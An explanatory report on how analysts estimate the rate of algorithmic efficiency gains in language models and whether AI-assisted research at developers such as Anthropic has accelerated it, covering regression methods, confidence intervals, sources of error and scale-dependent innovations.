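# Attributing Changes in Algorithmic Efficiency Trends to AI Assistance

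## What algorithmic progress is, and what attribution to AI would mean

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data, and it adds to the gains from buying more chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Computing hardware improves more slowly, doubling about every two years under Moore's law.

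Developers now use AI systems in this research, and at least one developer appears to be progressing faster than before. Attribution means trying to establish whether the AI systems caused the speed-up. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The cause matters because a speed-up that comes from AI may compound, with faster research yielding better AI systems that speed up the research again. It also matters because some developers' safety policies impose duties when AI speeds up research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic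 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Efficiency in units of compute

Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters through many arithmetic operations, and the total number of those operations is its training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a fixed level of capability. If a developer used 30 units of training compute on a model last year, and a new model matches it this year with 10, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. That pace is 3x a year, or a halving time of about seven and a half months for the compute required.

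Now let the developer spend the full 30 units again, with this year's methods. The result should be about as good as a model on which last year's methods would have used 90 units. Those 90 units are the new model's effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year × training compute

Each innovation has its own compute multiplier, the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. If a cleaner data set is worth 1.5x and a new model design 2x, together they give the 3x in the example, provided that neither gain depends on the other or on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this assumption as an oversimplification, since some innovations help large models more than small ones.

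Capability has no natural unit, so researchers combine results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The slope Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data implies that each tripling of training compute adds about seven ECI points. Because equal multiplications of compute add equal numbers of points, an acceleration factor of 2x, meaning two former years of progress in one, turns a pace of 3x a year into 9x, not 6x.

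The size of the implied algorithmic speedup also depends on which quantity has accelerated. If a capability index rises twice as fast while training compute keeps to its old trend, algorithmic efficiency must have more than doubled its pace. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold, which is more than three times its former pace on a log scale.

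Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, as when a new model matches last year's on a third of the compute. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability attainable at a fixed, large amount of compute, and it can be much slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 at roughly 16x to 60x a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute required for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, while advances at the frontier came mainly from more training compute.

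Part of the gap comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, using 3% of the teacher's training compute. This kind of gain requires an existing larger model. It reduces the compute needed to reach an old capability but does not advance the frontier, so a high rate of catch-up progress is poor evidence that the leading laboratories are moving faster.

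### From AI use to capability

The path from AI assistance to a better model has several steps, and Cunningham and colleagues model it as a chain in which the output of one step is an input to the next. In simplified form:

1. Research effort = F(researchers, capability of the AI they use, computing power that runs this AI, research compute)
2. New algorithmic gains = G(research effort, efficiency already reached)
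3. Capability = H(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Research compute is the computing power used for experiments that test ideas, as distinct from the final training of a model. It is the larger share of research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's total in 2024. The efficiency already reached enters the second line because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Capability, the output of the last line, is also an input to the first, which creates a feedback loop.

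Outsiders and insiders see different parts of the chain.

| Link | What outsiders can observe | What only the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| AI use raises the output of researchers | Public code, surveys that the company chooses to publish | Who uses which model for what, and how much computing power the AI assistants consume |
| Researchers and research compute produce algorithmic gains | Published methods, rough estimates of staff and chips | Experiment records, the compute behind each, the multiplier of each innovation |
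| Algorithmic gains and training compute produce capability | Scores and release dates of public models, estimates of their training compute | Exact training compute, scores of unreleased models |

Limited evidence of the first link is sometimes public. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This is evidence of more engineering output, but it doesn't show whether anyone trained a model more efficiently as a result.

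Outsiders have very little information about the middle link. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend to run AI systems for their own research. Their list of the biggest unknowns includes how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending is split, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Even capability is only partly visible, because developers hold some models back from release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi concedes that from public models alone one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept improving at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Access to internal models does not settle the matter either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's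 hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### The counterfactual

Attribution asks how fast algorithmic efficiency would have grown over the same months without the AI systems. The comparison is with an imagined present, and the previous year is only a stand-in for it. Suppose that efficiency used to grow 3x a year and now grows 9x, and that with its larger staff and budget, but no AI, the laboratory would have managed 4x. Since growth multiplies, the comparison belongs on a logarithmic scale:

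attributed share = (ln 9 − ln 4) / (ln 9 − ln 3) ≈ 74%

If ideas had become harder to find, and the laboratory would have slowed to 2.5x without AI, the same formula would give about 117%. The share can exceed 100% because AI would then have offset a slowdown as well as produced the whole visible gain.

"Without the AI systems" also needs a definition. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without access to any AI. But staff already had AI tools in 2025, and the earlier rate of progress includes whatever those tools contributed. To explain a change since 2025, one should therefore compare against a laboratory that kept its 2025 tools. One must also decide what that laboratory does with the resources it doesn't use on newer tools. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI stated in July 2026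 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the assistants, some of that compute would have run experiments.

Nobody can observe the imagined laboratory, and records of past models are a weak substitute. Epoch AI points out that we cannot even learn from them how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the training compute and the techniques of its day. Analysts therefore usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, much as economists estimate productivity. They count any rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, including rises caused by other changes.

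### Rival causes of a faster trend

More staff is the obvious alternative explanation for an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But steady staff growth is already part of the old trend, so staff would have to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration. The same holds for research compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-known models and found that the compute needed to develop the resource-intensive ones doubled every year. He also estimated that half of the 36 would have been possible even if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so extra research compute is a likelier explanation for some gains than for others.

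More training compute raises capability directly, so an analyst who underestimates the compute used will credit some of its effect to algorithms. More compute can also raise measured efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the historical gain came from running a few older innovations at larger scale. New data is another possible source of efficiency gains. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, cites laboratories' spending on data labelling, where two suppliers each had revenue of around $1 billion. AI systems now write some of the training data, which makes it harder to separate the effect of new data from that of AI assistance.

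A single breakthrough could also look like an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, contributed as much as almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A discovery of that size would sharply raise the rate of progress for the year, whoever made it, and the rate would fall back afterwards.

Chance affects measured algorithmic progress because so few models are near the frontier. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken at face value, a fivefold gain in one month implies a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

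Finally, the measure of progress may have changed. Developers can train models to do well on the tests, and indices include different tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index has more programming and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps on its own) than Epoch's, which gives more weight to mathematics. If AI has lately improved most at programming, Anthropic's index would show a sharper acceleration than Epoch's for the same models.

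### Three claims that people confuse

The best documented claim is that AI does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the new work would not have happened before, such as 800 fixes to a class of software errors, for which the engineer in charge would have budgeted four years of human work. These fixes are useful, but they don't necessarily make the next model cheaper to train.

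Showing that AI does a large share of the work does not establish that it raises the rate of progress. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, research goes only twice as fast, however many lines the AI writes. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has seen it in practice, where human review of code became a bottleneck once AI produced so much of it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used code counts to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research work people get done. If a line of code is as good as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. That result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, and uplift does not translate directly into algorithmic progress. Doubling the work of researchers will not double progress if they then have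 to wait for research compute. But the rate can rise a good deal even while people still direct the research, a possibility that METR (2026) faulted Anthropic's February risk report for missing.

A still stronger claim is that AI makes the rate of progress keep rising, which would give a curve that bends upwards, whereas a one-time uplift gives only a steeper line. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that speeds up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency to increase the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting the effect of better AI on research. Below that threshold, the feedback still adds to progress, but growth slows once the outside inputs stop growing. They roughly calculate from public figures that the feedback is currently below the threshold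 but strengthening. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one kind of improvement until it runs out of room. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips reaches 50% of its possible efficiency today, AI can double that efficiency only once.

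## Estimating the rate from past models

Showing that algorithmic progress has sped up requires knowing its earlier rate. Developers do not publish that rate, so outsiders estimate it from released models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived Epoch AI's halving time of eight months from a data set of this kind. Several later estimates likewise treat algorithmic progress as the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain.

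### The 2024 regression

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) of a text. Its loss is higher when it gives less probability to the token that actually follows, so a lower loss means a better model. Ho and colleagues used loss to measure capability. They collected results on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Researchers have reported scores on these sets for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, but only around 231 had all the information the analysis needed. They then kept at most three models from each paper, because near-copies would have made the result look more certain than it was.

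The starting point is a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Ho and colleagues used the Chinchilla law of 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. Neither affects E, the part of the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. To this law they added the calendar. They assumed that each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by one constant factor and the amount of data by another. Effective parameters and effective data therefore grow exponentially with the date, even if the real quantities stay the same, and the law becomes:

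L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

- L is the loss per token on the test text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that no model could avoid.
- A and B set the size of the two avoidable parts of the loss.
- α and β determine how quickly those parts shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year.
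- p and q are the yearly rates at which algorithmic progress shrinks the two parts.

The halving time follows from the fitted constants. A yearly shrinkage of p in the parameter term has the same effect as growth of p/α a year in N, because N enters the formula raised to the power α. For data the corresponding rate is q/β. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

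g = p/α + q/β

halving time in years = ln 2 / g

With the published values, p/α is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, and q/β is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. The sum is 0.96 a year, which gives a halving time of about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to many random resamplings of the data and reported the median halving time, 8.4 months. A halving time of T months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so a halving time of eight months means about 2.8x a year.

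Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero on its own. But when one is high in a resampling, the other is low, so their combined effect on compute is much better determined than either is alone. The estimates therefore support the conclusion that less compute was needed, but not whether this was because algorithms used parameters or training data more efficiently.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant gives each text its own A and B, and sets E to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from the data. It explains about 91% of the variation in loss among the left-out models.

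This yields a single average rate for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that their formula is unreliable for shorter periods, and they call their test for a change of pace statistically under-powered. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, but not later steps such as fine-tuning. It also counts better data as algorithmic progress. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

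### Why the paper has two intervals

The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months comes from the preprint's abstract. In the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This looks odd because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval.

The interval of 5 to 14 months (4.5 to 14.3 before rounding) comes from the preferred formula alone. It assumes that the formula is correct and reflects only the uncertainty from which models happen to be in the data. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled the halving times from all the formulas they compared and got a median of 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. This wider interval therefore also includes their uncertainty about the formula. The body of the paper labels it a 95% interval, but the abstract, which apparently rounds the same numbers, labels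 it 90%. A similar result already appeared later in the preprint, where the ten best formulas together gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

The preferred formula's own estimate also fell between the two versions, from 8.4 months to 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), which raises the yearly rate from 2.7x to 3.9x. The headline estimate stayed at roughly eight months because the pooled median is close to that.

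The difference looks larger in yearly factors. Five to 14 months means 1.8x to 5.3x a year, while 2 to 22 months means 1.5x to 64x. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the extremely fast end. Still, since nobody knows the right formula, the pooled interval better describes what the data can support.

### Estimates from newer models

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a hard mathematical problem. Tests of those abilities have the opposite weakness: leading models soon score close to 100%, and the test stops registering progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived tests into one long scale. They estimated the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

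score of model m on benchmark b = σ(s_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and s_b is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but the sets of benchmarks overlap, so the fit can place an old and a new model on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

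To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed a straight-line relation with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. k is hard to estimate because compute and algorithms improved together across the industry. The team used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. The team then used this value to calculate b for each model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year.

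The three Llama generations give different estimates, however. Llama 2 implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20x, and the range is 1x to 50x when statistical error is included. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

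Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the capability score with METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Their calculation is:

log rate of algorithmic progress = (yearly growth of log time horizon) / k − (yearly growth of log training compute)

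The slope k is now the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454. METR's finding that horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025 allows a rough check of the formula. That is growth of 1.19 a year on a natural-log scale, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.6 for effective compute, a 14-fold yearly increase. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. From the actual data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew at a log rate of 1.265, or 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 0.667 to 3.614, or roughly 2x to 37x.

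Time horizons reflect the finished model, so this estimate includes post-training. But the slope is estimated from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of those models' horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. An error in the slope, k, also affects the estimate more in one direction than the other. If k is smaller than they think, compute explains less of the improvement and the implied algorithmic progress rises quickly, which is why the interval extends so far upward.

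MIRI's catch-up estimate tracks how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls, without using a formula for the effect of compute. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. For each of several scores, the author selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any predecessor and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The slope varies by score. According to the MIRI post's discussion, the slopes at index scores of 30, 35 and 40 correspond to about 17x, 26x and 17x a year. The median slope is 16x a year, and a weighted mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, is about 60x. The range from 16x to 60x therefore reflects two ways of averaging the same slopes and is not a confidence interval.

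As a sanity check, the author also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Using one developer's models removes differences between companies, but a single pair gives only one slope, and Alibaba may have changed its data or relied more on distillation between the two. Critics think the estimate is too high because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. Later models also more often reason at length before answering, which uses compute that isn't counted in training compute. After weighing this evidence against earlier studies, the author expected catch-up progress of 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

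In Epoch AI's review of the literature, the error bars across estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The review also makes a simpler comparison between two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The latter does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models, this improvement amounts to 2x to 5x a year. The essay's best guess is 10x, with the caveat that this guess might change from day to day.

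| Estimate | What stays fixed | Data | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, preferred formula | Loss on standard texts | About 231 usable models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS, preferred formula | Same | Same | 3.9x | 2.1x–12x (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS, formulas pooled | Same | Same | 3.0x | 1.4x–130x (labelled both 90% and 95%) |
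| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Joint capability score | 38 benchmarks, slope from three Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x (range across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Same | Same | 9x | 3x–40x (range across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 50% time horizon | METR's results, slope from two model families | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
| MIRI, measured | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16x (median), 60x (weighted mean) | None |
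| MIRI, expected for the next year | Capability level | The author's judgement | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability level | The author's judgement after reviewing the literature | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Several of the central figures are near 3x a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three more in that range: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for the compute required, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of around 3x from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI's figure concerns pre-training up to 2023, Amodei's is an insider's guess, and the third concerns prices.

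### Where the errors come from

The leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and post-training compute is so poorly documented that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to estimate its growth. Even random errors in analysts' compute estimates can bias the result. In a regression, these errors make capability look less dependent on compute than it is, and the difference is attributed to the date, which is used as a proxy for algorithmic progress. Methods that pick out the most efficient models can also be biased, because a model whose compute has been underestimated looks unusually efficient and is more likely to be picked.

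Small samples make this worse. Each Llama family in the joint model contains four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a direct method like MIRI's, fitting lines to models within narrow bands of capability, some of which contained as few as six models. The estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of around 10x. In their 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues repeated the regression without transformers, on about half the data. The central estimate of the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means compute requirements were rising, so the smaller data set could not establish whether they rose or fell.

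Measures of capability are noisy too. Researchers test models with different settings, and on the older text benchmarks a model that can take more preceding text into account tends to achieve a lower loss. By a rough calculation in the 2024 preprint, longer contexts may have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Newer benchmarks may overstate capability if developers train models specifically to do well on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that developers advertise with scores from benchmarks that they don't. Scores from the advertised benchmarks were higher by about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the models they tested, though not about later ones.

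The choice of formula may matter most. From nearly the same data, Ho, Denain and colleagues obtained estimates of 2.7x, 6x and 20x a year. The lowest estimate comes from estimating k across all models with known compute and ignoring their dates. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method credits some of the algorithmic gain to compute. The highest comes from a regression that includes compute and date together. The two have risen in step for years, so the regression has little basis for dividing the credit between them. The 6x estimate comes from the Llama families, which avoid this problem but are few. All three assume that an innovation multiplies efficiency equally for small and large training runs.

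Most formulas also assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the regression will overstate the effect of compute and understate algorithmic progress, and if they have worse methods, the error is reversed. Epoch AI's essay cites an argument by Whitfill that the bias could be large in either direction, and that true algorithmic progress might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 regression implies. The essay, written by a co-author of the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

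### A doubling inside the error bars

Suppose algorithmic progress ran at 3x a year and then doubled its pace to 9x, so that the halving time dropped from 7.6 months to 3.8. This would be a major event for anyone trying to detect AI's effect on research, yet most of the intervals in the table contain both values. Those intervals include the one from Whitfill and colleagues, the pooled interval of the 2024 regression, both ranges from the joint capability model (3x only just), MIRI's forecast and Epoch AI's best guess. Only the interval for the preprint's preferred formula includes 3x and excludes 9x, and it does so by treating the formula as known.

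An acceleration from 3x to 9x would be hard to detect by estimating the two periods separately. On a natural-log scale, 3x is 1.10 and 9x is 2.20, so the rate doubles and the difference to be detected is 1.10. The interval from Whitfill and colleagues is about 2.95 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.75 if one ignores its lopsidedness. For two estimates with independent errors of this size, the standard error of the difference is 0.75 × √2, or 1.06. The doubling would then be about as large as one standard error, and chance often produces differences of that size. In practice the comparison would be even harder, because these intervals come from several years of data and a new, faster trend would at first provide only months.

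### When errors cancel

The calculation changes if the same method produces both estimates and makes much the same mistakes each time. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high still shows correctly that someone has lost two. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of two estimates, each with standard error s, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.9 and s = 0.75 this comes to 0.34, and the doubling from 3x to 9x would be more than three standard errors. The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, and whether an actual comparison comes close to it depends on the kind of error.

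A constant proportional error in training compute estimates does not change their growth rate. If Epoch AI's estimates were half the true figure for every model, the growth rate would still be right. A constant error in the growth rate is a little worse. If analysts think compute grows fourfold a year when it grows fivefold, they will overstate algorithmic progress in both periods by the same amount on a log scale. The difference between the periods will still be correct, but the acceleration factor will be too low because it is a ratio.

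A wrong slope k cancels only in part. Let a capability score on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues rise by 0.55 units a year, their estimate for the leading models, and then by 1.10, while training compute grows fourfold a year throughout. The two extreme Llama slopes give:

| Slope k | Implied progress before | Log rate before | Log rate after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 24x a year | 3.2 | 7.8 | 2.4x |
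| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 3.9x a year | 1.4 | 4.1 | 3.0x |

The slopes give very different rates of improvement, 24x and 3.9x a year, but only moderately different estimates of the acceleration. If training compute had also doubled its pace on a log scale, they would give the same acceleration, a factor of 2x. An analyst may therefore be able to say that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, even without knowing whether they improve fourfold or twenty-fold a year.

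Errors that change between the periods do not cancel, and AI development keeps changing in ways that produce them. If post-training grows from 10% to 50% of a model's training compute within a year, but analysts count only pre-training, total compute grows by 1.8 times the factor they measure. They credit that extra 1.8x to algorithms, which is just over half the distance from 3x to 9x on a log scale. Relying on release dates can cause a similar error. If developers cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three, fifteen months of progress appear within twelve, and a steady 3x a year looks like almost 4x. Retiring old benchmarks midway would also break the comparison, as would a slope k that differs for larger training runs.

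This cancellation is lost when the estimates being compared come from different methods. On a log scale, MIRI's median of 16x a year for 2023 to 2025 is 2.5 times the roughly 3x a year of 2012 to 2023. This does not establish that progress accelerated, because MIRI's figure includes post-training, uses another measure of capability and follows only the most compute-efficient models. The choice of method can produce a gap of that size by itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues drew estimates of 2.7x and 20x from nearly the same data, and these differ by a factor of three on a log scale.

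## Why measured efficiency can rise without new ideas

Most of the estimates above assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., November 2025, since revised) tests this assumption and concludes that the most important innovations save proportionally more as training runs grow. If this is right, a developer that trains larger and larger models with unchanged methods will appear to be improving its algorithms.

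### The experiments

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, replacing one component at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recording how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A component's compute multiplier is the ratio between the compute needed with and without it.

| Change | What the component does | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
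| Normalisation after each block → before it | Keeps intermediate values in a stable range | 1.87x |
| SGD → AdamW | Decides how to update the parameters | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal → rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44x |
| GeLU → SwiGLU | Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17x |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm | Sets the formula for normalisation | 1.09x |
| Older → newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the updates during training | Under 1.05x |

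The gains did not multiply as the usual theory assumes. When the team put four older components into the transformer at once, the measured difference was 1.33x, while multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55x. An old part may work badly among newer ones, so swapping in old parts one at a time can make each newer part look more valuable than it was.

The team also compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Three other innovations were hard to test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Including published estimates for these brought the total gain to about 76x. The 2024 regression implied a gain of 22,000x, about 290 times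 as large.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each design achieved at each amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The parameter A sets the height of the curve, and the parameter a sets its steepness. The fitted value of a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer with four older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components therefore improve the transformer by about the same factor at every scale, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. On the fitted curves, that advantage is 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower one.

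The other innovation that depends on scale is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to calculate, without training any models, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. They found that the older advice would require 1.2 times as much compute at 10^20 operations, but 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22. They do not know how many developers followed it.

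### The extrapolation to 2023

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023:

total gain = 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (the rest) ≈ 3,360

share of the two changes = (ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%

The remaining 2.6x combines the measured 1.33x for newer transformer components with a 2x estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models. The experiments measured the slopes and the small multipliers only at small scale. The 352x is extrapolated, and the 3.7x is calculated from another team's formula. The 88% is a share of this reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, and the reconstructed gain is itself 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x.

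According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the curve is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small errors in the slopes become large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. A better-tuned LSTM might also have a steeper curve, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

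Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in their 2024 regression and found almost none. They let the exponents α and β change from year to year, and the fitted changes were tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. A version of the formula in which these changes were the only form of progress predicted losses about as poorly as one with no algorithmic progress. But a gradual drift in the exponents poorly describes a single switch from one design to another. Published models also provide little evidence of how a very large LSTM would have performed, since developers moved to transformers as they scaled up.

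Cunningham and colleagues consider the experiments conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier, while Epoch AI finds them persuasive but not a "slam-dunk argument". The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for the 88% figure.

### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to the older version of the transformer and never changes its methods again. It only trains with more compute each year. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference asks how much compute an LSTM would have needed to reach the same loss. The fitted values of A are 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for this transformer, so the analyst solves:

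39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

measured gain = C_LSTM / C ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

| Training compute of the transformer | Avoidable loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14x |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62x |
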